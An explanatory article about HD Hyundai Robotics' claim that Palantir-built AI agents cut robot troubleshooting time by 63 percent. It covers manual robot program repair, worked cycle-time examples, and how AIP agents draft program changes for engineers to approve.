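# How HD Hyundai Robotics cut robot troubleshooting time by 63 percent with Palantir AI agents

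## What HD Hyundai Robotics announced

HD Hyundai Robotics is a South Korean company that makes industrial robots, mostly for car plants and logistics. On 1 November 2026 it said that AI agents it had developed with the US software company Palantir Technologies had cut its average problem-solving time by 63 percent, from 21.5 days to 7.9. The company has used the agents since August, as Lim reported in *HD Hyundai Robotics cuts troubleshooting time 63% with Palantir AI* (2026), so the lower average covers three months at most. The company also expects its robot programming costs to fall by more than half.

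The problems arise when a robot in a customer's plant, or about to go into service there, needs its movements corrected. According to *HD Hyundai Robotics, Palantir to slash robot programming costs with AI* (Ko, 2026), skilled engineers used to watch the robot on site and repeatedly adjust its work sequence, paths and speeds. Now the agents analyse the existing program and propose improvements, which the engineers refine from their own experience.

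Four terms in that account need a definition.

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that welds, lifts, assembles or palletises in a factory, mostly repeating the same tasks. It has little in common with the humanoid robots that get most of the press coverage.

A robot program is the set of stored instructions that the robot repeats. It specifies the positions the arm moves to, the order of the work, the paths and speeds between positions, and the signals the robot exchanges with other machines, such as a conveyor or welding power source.

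An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots, which reads and writes text and code) that uses software tools and data to work through a task in several steps. While a chatbot answers a question about a robot program, an agent can open the program, look up the robot's records, and suggest a change.

Physical AI is the industry's term for AI that perceives and acts through robots or other machines. HD Hyundai Robotics calls the Palantir project physical AI, though the label fits rather loosely. Going by the published description, the agents work on the robot's program, and an engineer reviews their proposals before the arm moves.

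### The Sovereignty Bootcamp

The figures first came out at Palantir's Sovereignty Bootcamp in New York. Ahn Seong-hwan (spelled Ahn Sung-hwan in some English reports), the chief technology officer of HD Hyundai Robotics, gave a keynote there on the company's physical AI strategy and its work with Palantir. The Korean press reports of 1 November give no date for the keynote beyond "recently".

"Sovereignty" here means a company's control over its own data and AI models while it uses AI from outside suppliers. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* describes a nine-point post in which Palantir urged institutions to keep their data and own their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The outlet read the post as a sales pitch against AI laboratories that charge by the token, a small unit of text.

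Palantir held the first bootcamp on 27 July 2026 and the second less than 30 days later. Speakers at the two events came from Palantir customers such as the chipmaker NVIDIA, the drug company Novartis, and NATO. Ahn spoke at the third, by which time about 450 executives from some 250 organisations had attended the series (홍, 2026, *HD현대로보틱스, 팔란티어와 '피지컬 AI' 고도화*).

Ahn gave the figure as a satisfied customer at a Palantir bootcamp. CX Today's *Palantir Says Sovereign AI Demand Is Climbing as Enterprises Fear Lock-In* notes that the event drew executives from both existing and prospective customers, and Palantir credited the first two bootcamps with bringing new customers on board faster. HD Hyundai Robotics also had a commercial interest, since it wants to expand its own business in physical AI. This isn't evidence that the figure is wrong, but it is a reason to want the underlying data, because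 both companies gain from a large improvement and nobody outside them has reported checking it.

Ko reports that Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer, said in the announcement that the two companies were choosing projects that could "deliver measurable results in the short term". He said Palantir would help connect the robots to its AI platform and find new business through that work. Senior executives from both companies will meet regularly as a steering committee to set priorities and choose further projects. The companies also plan to retrain field engineers as "on-site solution experts".

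### The company behind the robots

HD Hyundai Robotics is the robotics unit of HD Hyundai, a conglomerate best known for building ships. HD Hyundai is separate from Hyundai Motor Group, the carmaker that controls the US robot company Boston Dynamics. The two groups share a founder and the Hyundai name but have been separate businesses since the early 2000s.

HD Hyundai Robotics made 6,540 robots between January and September 2026, up from 4,566 in all of 2025, according to HD Hyundai's quarterly report, as cited in AFPBB News' *韓国HD現代ロボティクス、稼働率100％超…造船・重工業向けAIロボット開発へ* (2026). Of these, 51 handle flat display panels and the rest are industrial robots. Average utilisation rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2025 and 100.9 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Utilisation compares actual output with the company's own standard for what its plant can produce, so it can exceed 100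 percent. The standard for those nine months was 6,480 robots, 60 fewer than the company made.

Sales for the nine months came to 249.3 billion won, 10.8 percent above the total for 2025, while output was 43.2 percent above its 2025 total. Sales per robot made fell from about 49 million won in 2025 to about 38 million in 2026. This measure is crude because sales can include services and robots from earlier stock, but the decline is fairly clear. The company also made a net loss of about 4.4 billion won. It still imports many of its motors and reducers (the gear units in a robot's joints) and is trying to find more suppliers and get more of these parts from Korea.

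Someone has to program a robot and adjust it on site before it can do useful work. HD Hyundai Robotics was losing money and suddenly shipping far more robots, so its accounts suggest it had an interest in getting more out of each engineer's hours. However, the reason the company gave for the project was that work depending on individual experience is hard to standardise.

Most of the company's new products of 2026 are robots that carry heavy loads in car plants and warehouses. In November it began selling a one-ton robot, the HDT1000-33, for lines that build engines for construction equipment, as EconoTimes' *HD Hyundai Robotics Starts Selling One-Ton Robot for Heavy Industry* reports. It has also developed a robot for shipyards that scans the workpiece to find the seam to weld, without a design drawing. Its collaborative robots for shipyards, which are arms light and slow enough to work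 near people, weld hull sections.

The company's more ambitious work fits the term physical AI better than the Palantir agents do. On 21 October, at the FIX 2026 exhibition in Daegu, it showed a robot with two arms and five-fingered hands. A "robot foundation model", a single AI model trained on data from many kinds of robot work, is supposed to let the robot recognise its surroundings and generate its own movements. The company wants the robot to sort parts and prepare them for assembly at first, and later to weld and paint. It is also developing a humanoid welding robot for shipyards with the US firm Persona AI and other partners. In October 2025, it raised 180 billion won from the state-owned Korea Development Bank and the investment firm KY PE, partly to pay for such projects.

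The company discusses these machines and the troubleshooting agents under one heading, so they are easy to confuse. The 63 percent figure applies only to the agents and is not evidence of how well the two-armed robot works or whether a foundation model can weld.

### Palantir and the HD Hyundai group

Palantir sells software that brings an organisation's scattered data together and lets people, and now AI models, act on it. Foundry is its data platform, and the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects language models to the data in Foundry.

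Palantir became known for its government work, but commercial customers now provide slightly more than half of its revenue. They accounted for $1.168 billion of the $2.313 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026, when total revenue rose 96 percent from a year earlier, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The United States supplied 84 percent of the total, leaving about $376 million from the rest of the world, which may help explain why Palantir would showcase a large Korean manufacturer. In October, a Palantir executive told the Yonhap news agency that South Korea was the company's strongest market outside the United States (오, *팔란티어 "한국, 미국 밖 최강 시장"…제조·국방 AI 공략(종합)*, 2026).

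HD Hyundai began working with Palantir in 2021, long before the robot agents, starting at its oil refiner, HD Hyundai Oilbank. The companies say Palantir's software has helped Oilbank run the refinery, choose which crude oil to buy, and predict when equipment will need maintenance. Palantir also took a $20 million stake in the refiner.

The group, then called Hyundai Heavy Industries Group, next ran pilot projects at two of its shipbuilders in January and May 2022. That September it signed a contract to bring Foundry to all its shipbuilding and marine subsidiaries, as Choi reported in *Hyundai Heavy Group Partners with US Palantir to Build Advanced Smart Shipyard*. The contract was for a project called Future of Shipyard, which aims to create a highly automated yard by 2030 and includes a digital twin, a virtual copy of the yard that follows the work from design to production. The Asia Business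 Daily's *Jeong Gi-seon, Senior Vice Chairman of HD Hyundai, Discusses 'AI Shipyard'* dates the shipyard collaboration to 2021, a year before the contract. Both dates could be right if the two companies worked together informally first.

At the time of the 2022 contract, the group was also considering Foundry for its construction equipment and electrical businesses. Choi's report does not list robotics among the candidates. In January 2026, a group-wide agreement between HD Hyundai and Palantir extended access to Foundry and AIP to robotics, electric systems and after-sales ship servicing. Some of these affiliates were to use the two platforms for the first time. The companies also planned a joint centre to train HD Hyundai employees in the software, and described the alliance as Palantir's largest and longest of its kind in Korea. They did not disclose its value.

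The agents were first used in August, seven months after the January agreement. That is quick for a heavy-industry group, but other parts of HD Hyundai had been working with Foundry for years, and Palantir already had "forward-deployed engineers" there, its term for staff who work inside a customer's business and build software there. On 21 October, the day before the Yonhap interview, some of these engineers were installing AI models on a ship at an HD Hyundai site in Busan. The number who worked on the robot project is not public.

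### What the companies left out

The coverage of 1 November, half a dozen articles in two languages, effectively has one source, the company itself. The Korea Herald's *HD Hyundai Robotics partners with Palantir on AI solutions* (2026) cites a company press release, and the other articles attribute the same facts to the company in much the same order. They quote Ahn and Taylor but no customer or outside engineer. AFPBB News' long article on the company three weeks later covers its production, finances and AI plans but does not mention the agents.

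Several basic facts are missing from these reports:

- **The number of problems.** An average of 7.9 days could come from a dozen cases or from several hundred.
- **The types of problem.** A robot that pauses too long between two welds and a robot that keeps hitting a fixture can both count as problems, and they may take very different amounts of work to fix.
- **The customers.** Without a name or even an industry, no one can ask a factory whether its robots came back into service sooner, or whether the fixes held.
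- **The AI model.** AIP can work with more than one language model, and the companies have not said which one reads the robot programs. The models of late 2026 differ a good deal in ability and price, so another robot maker cannot tell what it would need to repeat the result.
- **The cost.** There is no figure for the software, for the computing, or for the time that Palantir's engineers and HD Hyundai's own staff spent on building the agents. The expected saving on programming has nothing to be set against.

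Some of these omissions are normal. Robot makers rarely discuss their customers' production problems in public, and it would look odd for a company to publish its service records just after speaking at an event about protecting corporate data. Leaving out the number of cases is harder to excuse, because the company must have counted them to calculate an average, and the total wouldn't reveal any customer's secrets.

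## How engineers fix a robot program by hand

HD Hyundai Robotics has not published its service procedure, and it says little about the old way of working except that engineers watched and adjusted robots on site. Its manuals show what an engineer can do at each step, and the order of the steps is much the same at any robot maker. This gives a general picture of the work, but not the details of the cases behind the 21.5-day average.

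Most of the manuals carry the company's earlier name, Hyundai Robotics. They cover several generations of its controller, the cabinet of electronics that stores the program and drives the motors. The current generation is the Hi6, which followed the Hi5 and Hi5a.

### What a robot program contains

The basic unit of a program is the step, which Hyundai Robotics' *2.3 Step* defines as one position that the robot reaches through a movement. Each step needs a command with the conditions for getting there. On the Hi5a, according to Hyundai Robotics' *2.5.2. Parameter of step command sentence*, the word MOVE comes first and these settings follow:

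- Interpolation, or the shape of the path. L means a straight line and C an arc. With P, each joint simply turns to its final angle, so the tool usually swings along a curve that nobody drew.
- The pose, meaning where the tool should be and which way it should point.
- The speed, in millimetres per second, centimetres per minute, a percentage of the maximum, or as a time in seconds.
- The accuracy, from 0 to 7. This is how close the arm must come to the position before it turns towards the next one, and 0 is the strictest.
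- The number of the tool on the end of the arm, from 0 to 15.

An engineer can add a condition that ends the move early, such as a signal from a sensor, and a written note.

The invented program below uses a simplified version of that format. The robot lifts a box off a conveyor with a vacuum gripper and puts it on a pallet.

```
1  S1  MOVE P, P1, S=60%,        A=3, T=1   ' above conveyor
2      WAIT DI5                             ' box has arrived
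3  S2  MOVE L, P2, S=300mm/sec,  A=0, T=1   ' down to box
4      DO3=1                                ' vacuum on
5      DELAY 0.3                            ' let grip build up
6  S3  MOVE L, P3, S=1000mm/sec, A=3, T=1   ' lift
7  S4  MOVE L, P4, S=1000mm/sec, A=3, T=1   ' across to pallet
8  S5  MOVE L, P5, S=300mm/sec,  A=0, T=1   ' set down
9      DO3=0                                ' vacuum off
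10     END
```

Even a ten-line program can go wrong in several ways. On line 6, A=3 saves a fraction of a second by letting the arm start turning towards the pallet slightly before it has finished lifting, but this would be a mistake if the conveyor had a high side rail. The 0.3 seconds on line 5 might be too long for a sealed carton and too short for a dusty sack.

A real job is spread across more programs. Hyundai Robotics' *4.3. Program configuration* lists those in the maker's standard palletising job: a main program (number 1), separate programs for switching the vacuum on and off (51 and 50 in the motion listing), one for variables (200), one for the home and pick-up positions (400), and further groups for the loading patterns, the pallet's coordinates and the motion itself. In the worked example in Hyundai Robotics' *5.3.2. Job program changing and position recording*, program 200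 holds the height for picking up and setting down. If a gripper stops too high above every box, the fault shows up in the motion program, but the number to correct may be in another file.

### From the customer's call to a diagnosis

Customers report symptoms, such as a robot that drops boxes, stops twice a shift, or has become the slowest machine on the line. Someone at the robot's maker then decides how urgent the problem is and whether it needs a visit. *A/S Support*, from Rainbow Robotics, another Korean robot maker, lists the usual steps as a request, a review by the service team, and then remote support or a visit.

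The first delay can come before anyone looks at the robot. Customer support for the company's collaborative robots is open on weekdays from 09:00 to 18:00, according to Hyundai Robotics' *Hyundai YL005 Maintenance Manual*. A customer whose robot fails at 19:00 on a Friday would wait 62 hours for support to open, unless a service contract provides faster help.

The engineer then has to find out whether the cause is in the robot's hardware, its program, the part it handles, or the equipment around it. Suppose a robot starts setting boxes down a centimetre out of place. Someone may have recorded the position badly, the stop on the conveyor may have shifted, or the customer may have switched to softer boxes. The encoder, the sensor that measures the angle of a joint, could also be bad. Hyundai Robotics links bad encoders to position errors and to shaking when the arm stops. An engineer who re-records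 the position to make up for a failing encoder may well have to return within weeks.

Engineers use software to narrow the search. The programs in HD Hyundai Robotics' *Application software* include HRHistoryViewer, which displays the robot's past errors and stops, and HRLoad, which uses a tool's weight and balance to calculate whether the tool overloads the arm. But a two-second pause between moves raises no error. To find its cause, the engineer can watch the input and output signals on the controller's monitoring screens. The program may be correctly waiting for a sensor on the conveyor.

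Technicians can now do some troubleshooting remotely that once required a trip to the plant. *Hyundai Robots Launches New Remote Service Control Center for Industrial Robot Maintenance* (Price, 2021) describes a service in which a support centre processes the robot's error logs and status messages, and technicians guide the customer via smart glasses or a phone. If the service was still running in 2026, the 21.5 days probably already included some remote diagnosis.

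When hardware is at fault, waiting for a part can take longer than the rest of the repair. Hyundai Robotics supplies parts for eight years after it discontinues a model and offers limited supply for two more, and delivery gets slower as the model ages. It discontinued the Hi5 controller in 2015 and listed 2025 as the last year for its main parts. It has run out of motors and controller boards for the older Hi3 generation. Qualified people can also be scarce, because only experts who have taken the company's training may replace an integrated drive module, which houses the encoder. An AI agent that proposes program changes can't shorten the wait for parts or for these experts.

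### Backup and the site visit

The engineer backs up the program before changing anything. According to Hyundai Robotics' *4.2 File Management*, the Hi6 runs the robot from files on its main board, and the backup is stored on a USB stick or the teach pendant (the handheld screen and keypad for operating the robot). This takes minutes unless the copies differ. A customer's technician may have changed a speed or a position since the last visit, and then someone has to decide which version to use.

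The engineer must also decide whether to travel. HRWorkbench, another of the company's programs, lets an engineer edit files on a Hi6 controller over a network, so changing one number doesn't always require a trip. But many factories close their production networks to outsiders, and it is hard to tell why a box slips without seeing it happen.

At the plant, the engineer has to stop a robot that the customer needs running. A busy line may be free only between shifts or at the weekend, so two hours of adjustment can easily be spread over several days.

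The right engineer may also be busy elsewhere. According to 홍, the company's field engineers have until now written programs, installed robots and commissioned them (adjusted them until they work in production). If the same engineers also troubleshoot, a customer with a slow robot has to compete for them with customers whose new robots don't work yet. The jump in production in 2026 probably hasn't helped, though the company has published no staffing figures.

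### Adjusting the robot and trying it out

Teaching means programming a robot by moving it to each position and recording that position. Hyundai Robotics' *2.1.1 Operation Method* describes this procedure for the Hi6. The engineer checks that the area inside the safety fence is clear, turns the pendant's mode switch to manual, selects the program and turns on the motors. Pressing the enabling switch on the back of the pendant releases the brakes. The engineer then moves the arm with the jog keys and touches "Record" when it reaches the right position.

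It makes sense to settle the sequence first, then the paths, then the speeds, because a new path can make an old speed unsafe. In the sequence, the engineer looks for moves the robot could skip. For instance, the program in Hyundai Robotics' *4.3.10. Palletizing and slip sheet motion program* sends the arm to its home position only when there is a change, such as a different workpiece or a slip sheet to insert between layers. Returning home after every box would waste time. To change a path, the engineer may only need to add a MOVE line that sends the arm through an extra point to clear an obstacle.

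The engineer then tests the program on the Hi6, playing it back one command at a time, one step at a time, or through to the end. Hyundai Robotics' *2.1.3 Step Forward/Backward* explains that in the command and step settings the arm ignores the accuracy value and goes all the way to each recorded position, but in automatic operation it cuts the corners. The "end" setting follows the automatic path. An arm that clears a post in a command or step run could therefore clip it in production.

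The engineer also chooses whether to run the program's other functions during the test. Switching them off lets the engineer check the path alone, but it also disables the interlocks, the signals that stop the robot and neighbouring machines from getting in each other's way.

After that, the robot runs at working speed with real boxes, and the engineer watches, changes something and runs it again. This is slow when faults are rare. If a robot drops one box in 500 at random, and the engineer's change did nothing, there is still a 37 percent chance that it won't drop any of the next 500. The chance of a run without a drop falls to 5 percent only at about 1,500 boxes.

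Finally, the customer decides whether to accept the result, usually by checking the cycle time (the seconds the robot needs for one round of its task) and the quality of the work over an agreed run. If the plant packs a product only on Thursdays, that product can't be tested until Thursday.

### Teaching at the robot or programming on a simulator

An engineer can do much of this away from the robot through offline programming, which means writing and testing the program on a computer with a 3D model of the robot and its surroundings. The company's simulator for the Hi5 generation, HRSpace3, includes a virtual controller, so it can estimate the tool's path and the cycle time as precisely as the real controller does, according to Hyundai Robotics' *1.1. About HRSpace3*. It can simulate up to ten robots at once, as well as the signals between a robot and other devices. The engineer saves the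 result as a file and copies it to the real controller.

The main argument for programming offline is that the line can keep running. ABB's *The world's most used offline programming tool for robotics* makes the same case for a rival product, RobotStudio. Both claims come from vendors describing their own software, but the point is hard to dispute. An engineer at a desk can try twenty versions of a path in an afternoon without the risk of damaging a gripper. According to the Hyundai manual, correcting problems after the robot has been installed and taught delays mass production, so it is better to find them early.

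Teaching has the advantage of using the real equipment, while a simulator contains only what someone has put into it. If the fitters bolted the conveyor down eight millimetres from its position in the drawing, a path that is correct in the simulator will miss its target. Few models include a hose that snags or a carton that sags in damp weather. HRSpace3 also lacks some of the controller's functions, including online tracking and cooperation control.

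In practice, engineers can combine the two methods by building the program offline and then correcting its positions at the robot. Teaching is probably quicker for a small repair, such as one position that is slightly off, because a simulation needs an accurate model of the plant to be useful. The simulator is better when a robot is too slow and there are many possible changes to compare.

### A worked example: making a palletising robot faster

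In a hypothetical case, a robot stacks five boxes on a pallet each cycle. Each box takes four moves, so a cycle has 20 moves of 1.2 metres each. The customer wants a shorter cycle, and the engineer considers raising the top speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second.

Assume that the arm starts each move from rest, speeds up at a steady rate *a* until it reaches speed *v*, and brakes at the same rate. Speeding up takes *v/a* seconds and covers *v²/2a* metres, and braking takes the same again. That leaves *d* − *v²/a* metres of the distance *d* to cover at full speed, which takes *d/v* − *v/a* seconds. Added together, the time for one move is

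t = d/v + v/a

With *a* at 4 metres per second squared, the times are:

| Top speed | One move | 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.45 s | 29.0 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.175 s | 23.5 s |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.10 s | 22.0 s |

Raising the programmed speed by 50 percent cuts the moving time by only 19 percent, because the arm spends more of each move speeding up and braking. Raising it further to 2.0 metres per second saves another 1.5 seconds. Settings above about 2.2 metres per second save no more time, because the arm has to start braking before it reaches that speed.

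The whole cycle improves by a smaller percentage. If gripping, releasing and waiting take another 9 seconds, the cycle falls 14 percent, from 38 to 32.5 seconds. If the conveyor takes 36 seconds to deliver five boxes, the robot will have to wait for them, so the customer saves only 2 of the 5.5 seconds.

The engineer might still reject the higher speed. At 1.5 metres per second, the arm and its load carry 2.25 times as much energy as at 1.0, and at the same rate of braking they need 28 centimetres to stop instead of 12.5. On a curved path, the sideways pull on the box also rises 2.25 times, which may be more than the suction cups can hold. A loosely hanging load can keep swinging after the arm stops. If the robot has to wait half a second for each of the five boxes to settle, the waiting uses up 2.5 of the 5.5 seconds.

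Wear is harder to quantify. A shorter cycle means the motors and reducers in the joints start and stop more often per shift. Hyundai Robotics' *Hyundai Yl005* calls for more frequent checks of the company's collaborative robots when they work under severe conditions. A customer who needs only a few more boxes an hour may not want to pay for more maintenance.

A gentler solution may be to remove unnecessary moves. If four of the 20 moves are unnecessary, removing them cuts the moving time to 23.2 seconds at the old speed, slightly less than the faster robot takes to make all 20. Only someone who knows why those moves are there can tell that they are unnecessary.

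### Why the work is hard to standardise

Two good engineers could fix this robot differently. One might raise the speed and fit stronger suction cups, while the other removes moves, and the customer might accept either result. The program then contains the new numbers but usually not the reasons for them. A line with S=60% doesn't show whether the engineer tried 80 percent and saw a box slip, or typed 60 on the first day and never came back to it. Engineers can add a note to each line in the controller, but they don't have to. Without one, the next engineer has to find the reason by experiment or ask a colleague, who may have left.

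Price quotes an HD Hyundai Robotics official who admitted in 2021 that the company's after-sales service had "remained at an inconsistent level so far". Song Young-hoon, an executive at the company, made a related point about shipyard welding in an interview with 류 (2026), in *피지컬 AI, 너 내 동료가 돼라…HD현대가 그리는 미래 조선소*. The article describes how know-how had stayed with individual skilled workers, and how data from robots could turn it into something the company owns. HD Hyundai Robotics has published nothing on how much its engineers' results differ, so the size of the problem is unknown.

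HD Hyundai Robotics has already standardised the parts of the job that fit into rules. According to its manual, the old Hi4 controller could take a user through a fault with a series of yes-or-no questions, and the Hi6 manual now has a chatbot. HRpal generates loading patterns and palletising programs automatically. These tools help with a fault that has an error number, or with a pallet that nobody has programmed yet. They are less useful when a robot runs without errors but is four seconds too slow, and the engineer has to judge how much faster that particular load can safely move.

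## What the AI agent does

The companies have published little about the agents beyond the basic division of work. Lim says engineers "review and refine" what an agent proposes. 홍 writes that the companies have combined AI, simulation and the engineers' judgement in a single workflow.

The reports don't make clear whether the agent runs the simulation itself or an engineer runs it after reading the proposal, or whether the agent writes new program lines or only describes a change in words. They mention robot programs but not alarms or service records, so the agent may not see the customer's complaint. Ko quotes Palantir's Ryan Taylor on integrating HD Hyundai's robots with AIP "going forward", which suggests that the agents now work on copies of the programs, without a live connection to the machines.

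Palantir's public documentation covers what Foundry and AIP can do for any customer. Which of these functions HD Hyundai Robotics uses is unknown.

### How a company's data reaches the agent

A robot maker's records are usually scattered. Program backups may be on a file server, service requests in a customer database, and notes from site visits on an engineer's laptop. An engineer who knows where to look can piece together the history of one robot, but a language model can use only the records that someone has connected to it.

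According to Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, Foundry uses connectors to bring data from the source systems into datasets, which can hold documents and images as well as tables. Pieces of code called transforms then clean the data. For example, if a robot's serial number has a hyphen in the service database but not in the factory database, a transform can make them match. Foundry also records how it produced each dataset, so an engineer can trace a wrong value back to its origin.

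The datasets sit beneath the ontology, Palantir's name for a model of a company's objects, the links between them and the actions allowed on them. A row in a table becomes an object, a column becomes one of its properties, and a relationship between two tables becomes a link. Palantir's *The Ontology system* compares the objects to nouns and the actions to verbs. An action type defines a change that someone may make, the information it requires and the conditions it must meet.

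HD Hyundai Robotics has not shown its ontology. An invented one for robot service might contain these objects:

| Object | Some of its properties | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Model, controller generation, tool, load | Site, program versions, alarms |
| Program version | File, date, author, reason for the change | Robot, past repairs |
| Alarm | Error number, time, program line | Robot, program version |
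| Past repair | Symptom, cause, change made, cycle time before and after | Robot, program versions |
| Site | Customer, product, conveyor rate, hours when the line can stop | Robots |

Much of the agent's usefulness would come from the links between records. If a customer complains about dropped boxes, the agent can go from the robot to its program versions and find that someone raised a speed two days before the first drop. If the records were in separate systems, an engineer would have to think of comparing the dates to notice this.

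The actions in this ontology might include drafting a program change, approving it and closing the case. The company could also set a condition on approval so that nobody can save a new version without giving a reason for the change. But software can't recover reasons that are missing from older records. If an engineer closed a case in 2023 with only the words "adjusted, OK", an agent can't tell from that record what was changed or why.

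### Tools, permissions and approval

A language model on its own produces only text. To open a robot program, it uses a tool, which is a kind of request that it writes in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input.

Palantir's *Tools* lists six types of tool. An object query looks things up in the ontology, and developers can limit it to certain objects and properties. A function runs ordinary code, so it would be the natural way to start a simulation or calculate a cycle time. An action changes something in the ontology, and a command triggers an operation in another Palantir application. The agent can also update a value in the application where the user is working, or stop and ask for clarification. A service agent would probably need to ask often, since "the robot is slow" could mean several things.

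The agent's permissions come from either the person using it or the project it belongs to. Palantir gives the example of a medical manufacturer that lets many people test a planned reallocation but only a few trigger a purchase order. A robot maker could similarly let the agent read and simulate any program but allow only a qualified engineer to release a new version.

Developers also decide whether an action runs automatically or waits for the user to confirm it. According to Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Agent Studio*, commands wait by default for the user to choose "Reject" or "Approve". A reply to AryanThadani02 in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a thread on Palantir's community forum, explains that the agent fills in the action's details and the user can change them before running it. This is close to the reported division of labour.

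Palantir's *platform overview* describes storing a model's output in the ontology as "proposals" for people to review later, so engineers don't have to wait while the model runs. An agent could go through a hundred robot programs overnight and have proposals ready for the engineers in the morning.

AIP logs the actions that people and agents take, and developers can trace how one step led to another, according to Palantir's *AIP architecture*. The standard view of past runs goes back seven days. HD Hyundai Robotics now takes 7.9 days on average to solve a problem, so to follow a typical case from start to finish it would have to export the logs, which Palantir's software allows.

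Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* describes two further safeguards. Checkpoints require a person to acknowledge or justify a decision that the AI suggested. Rollback returns the system to an earlier version of a model when the new one causes problems. Rollback would not restore an old program on a robot in a customer's plant, so an engineer still needs the backup for that.

### Forward-deployed engineers and the choice of model

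Palantir's forward-deployed engineers do most of the work of building all this on site for each customer. Akshay Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, explained their role to reporters in Seoul in October, according to 김 (2026), in *팔란티어 "한국 AI 경쟁력, 모델 개발보다 산업 현장에 달렸다"*. The engineers also take part in decisions about Palantir's core products, so a problem in one factory can lead to a new feature for all customers. Palantir sends many engineers at the start, withdraws most of them once the customer can run the system, and sends them back when the customer wants to use AI for something new.

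On a robot project, such engineers might write code to read program files from three generations of controllers, or agree with the service department on what counts as a past repair. They would also need people from the robot maker who know which alarms matter and which ones workers usually ignore. Chad Wahlquist, Palantir's head of AI architecture, made a similar point at the Seoul event when he said that factories need skilled workers who know the site, rather than people with doctorates.

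Palantir may not have supplied the simulator. In January, HD Hyundai and Palantir said that Palantir's platforms coordinate the work in shipbuilding, while other technology partners lead on digital twins and 3D models. A similar arrangement would make sense in robotics, because HD Hyundai Robotics already sells simulation software for its own robots.

The customer chooses the language model. AIP offers commercial models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and open ones such as Llama, and customers can also connect their own. Krishnaswamy said commercial customers can use Chinese models too. Palantir promises in *AIP security and privacy* that the providers of the outside models it offers neither keep customers' data nor train on it.

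A robot maker can compare models on its own problems with AIP Evals, a testing tool in AIP that runs the same cases through different models and measures how much the answers vary between runs. HD Hyundai Robotics could take 50 closed service cases, hide the solutions, and count how often each model produces a fix that an experienced engineer would accept. It is not publicly known whether the company did this before August.

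### From a complaint to a proposal

Agents that diagnose faults or repair code tend to gather evidence, form a hypothesis, try a change and then check the result. HD Hyundai's agents probably work similarly, but the company has confirmed only the analysis and the proposal.

The agent would start by searching for similar past problems. Matching words misses many of them, because one engineer writes "drops cartons" and another "loses boxes on the way to the pallet". Agents therefore often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the search can find both descriptions. A filter can then remove cases that involve a different gripper or controller.

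*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* applies this idea to machine monitoring. The 2025 paper describes an agent that retrieves earlier cases with similar signals and uses them to assess a new fault, and it sets out four levels of assistance:

1. The agent finds information and helps manage alarms and reports.
2. It diagnoses a fault when an analyst asks.
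3. It raises or verifies alarms, and an analyst confirms them.
4. It writes maintenance reports by itself for faults that are well understood and keep coming back, such as those in cables and sensors.

HD Hyundai's agents seem closest to the second level, although they also suggest what to change. The paper recommends more testing before anyone relies on the third level in the field.

Next, the agent has to parse the program, or break it into parts whose function it can identify. It has to determine where the arm goes, how fast it moves, and which signals it waits for, and follow references to other files. Conventional software can do most of this more predictably than a language model. The model is more useful for working out the purpose of a section of the program, especially when the only clue is an old note.

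The agent then forms a hypothesis about the cause. If a robot pauses before every pick, for example, it might have a slow conveyor, a dirty sensor or a forgotten delay in its program. A good agent looks for the check that best separates these explanations. Here, checking when the sensor signal arrives would help. If the signal comes early and the arm still waits, the programmed delay is the likely cause.

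*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) turns this process into a game. The agent receives all the sensor readings from a simulated appliance at the start. In each later turn, it names a possible fault, takes an action and chooses one sensor to read again. The game ends when the agent names the right fault or runs out of time. In real repairs, an action based on a wrong diagnosis can damage the appliance and make it harder to fix, even if the agent finds the true fault later, which is a good reason to let an agent experiment on a simulated robot before anyone works on the real one.

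*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, tests how well models recommend an inspection or repair after a monitoring rule has detected an abnormal condition. Experts have written good rules for detecting faults in equipment such as chillers and wind turbines, but choosing the repair still depends on scarce experience with the particular machine. Robot service has a similar gap between seeing the error number on the controller and deciding which line to change.

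The agent then drafts an edit, preferably a small one, because an engineer can review one changed line much faster than a rewritten program. It runs the edited program in a simulator and reads the path, the cycle time and any errors. If the arm can't reach a position, the agent revises the edit and tries again. Developers normally limit the number of attempts, because an agent with a wrong hypothesis can keep producing new versions indefinitely.

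Finally, the agent compares the old and new programs under the same conditions and writes a report. The engineer needs the proposed change, the evidence for it, and a list of what the agent did not check.

### A proposal for the palletising robot

The palletising robot from the earlier example stacks five boxes in 38 seconds, and the customer wants it to go faster. Suppose the last of the four moves for each box returns the arm to its home position. The arm has to be there after the fifth box, when another machine lays a slip sheet on the pallet, but the program does nothing there after the first four boxes.

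An agent with access to the invented ontology above might produce this proposal:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Delete the return to the home position after boxes 1 to 4. Keep it after box 5. |
| Reason | The program contains no wait, signal or other function at the home position after the first four boxes. |
| Simulated cycle | 32.2 s if the next box is always ready. 36 s at the conveyor's present rate. |
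| Collisions in simulation | None. |
| Alternative | Raise the top speed from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s. The cycle would be 32.5 s, or 36 s with the present conveyor. |
| Case against the alternative | At another site, boxes slipped at 1.4 m/s on a robot with the same suction cups. |
| Not checked | The air hose, which is missing from the 3D model. |
| Question for the engineer | Does any other machine use the signal that the robot is at home? |

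The proposal saves the engineer some searching. Another engineer might have handled the slipping boxes at the other site and described them in a report that nobody had opened since. The conveyor's rate, which comes from the site record, changes the decision. At that rate, both options give the customer a 36-second cycle, so there is no reason to accept the extra strain of the higher speed.

The question at the end may be the most valuable part. For example, a label printer beside the conveyor might wait for the home signal before it prints. If the agent's change went straight to the robot, the production line would stop after the first box, and a simulator that doesn't include the printer would give no warning. An engineer who has worked beside the printer would recognize the problem and could refine the change by triggering the printer with a different signal, which adds one line to the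 program.

A language model can also write a proposal like this when its reasoning is poor. The table would look just as tidy if the agent had overlooked a wait in another file. Linking each entry to the program line, repair or simulation run it came from helps the engineer check the entries that matter.

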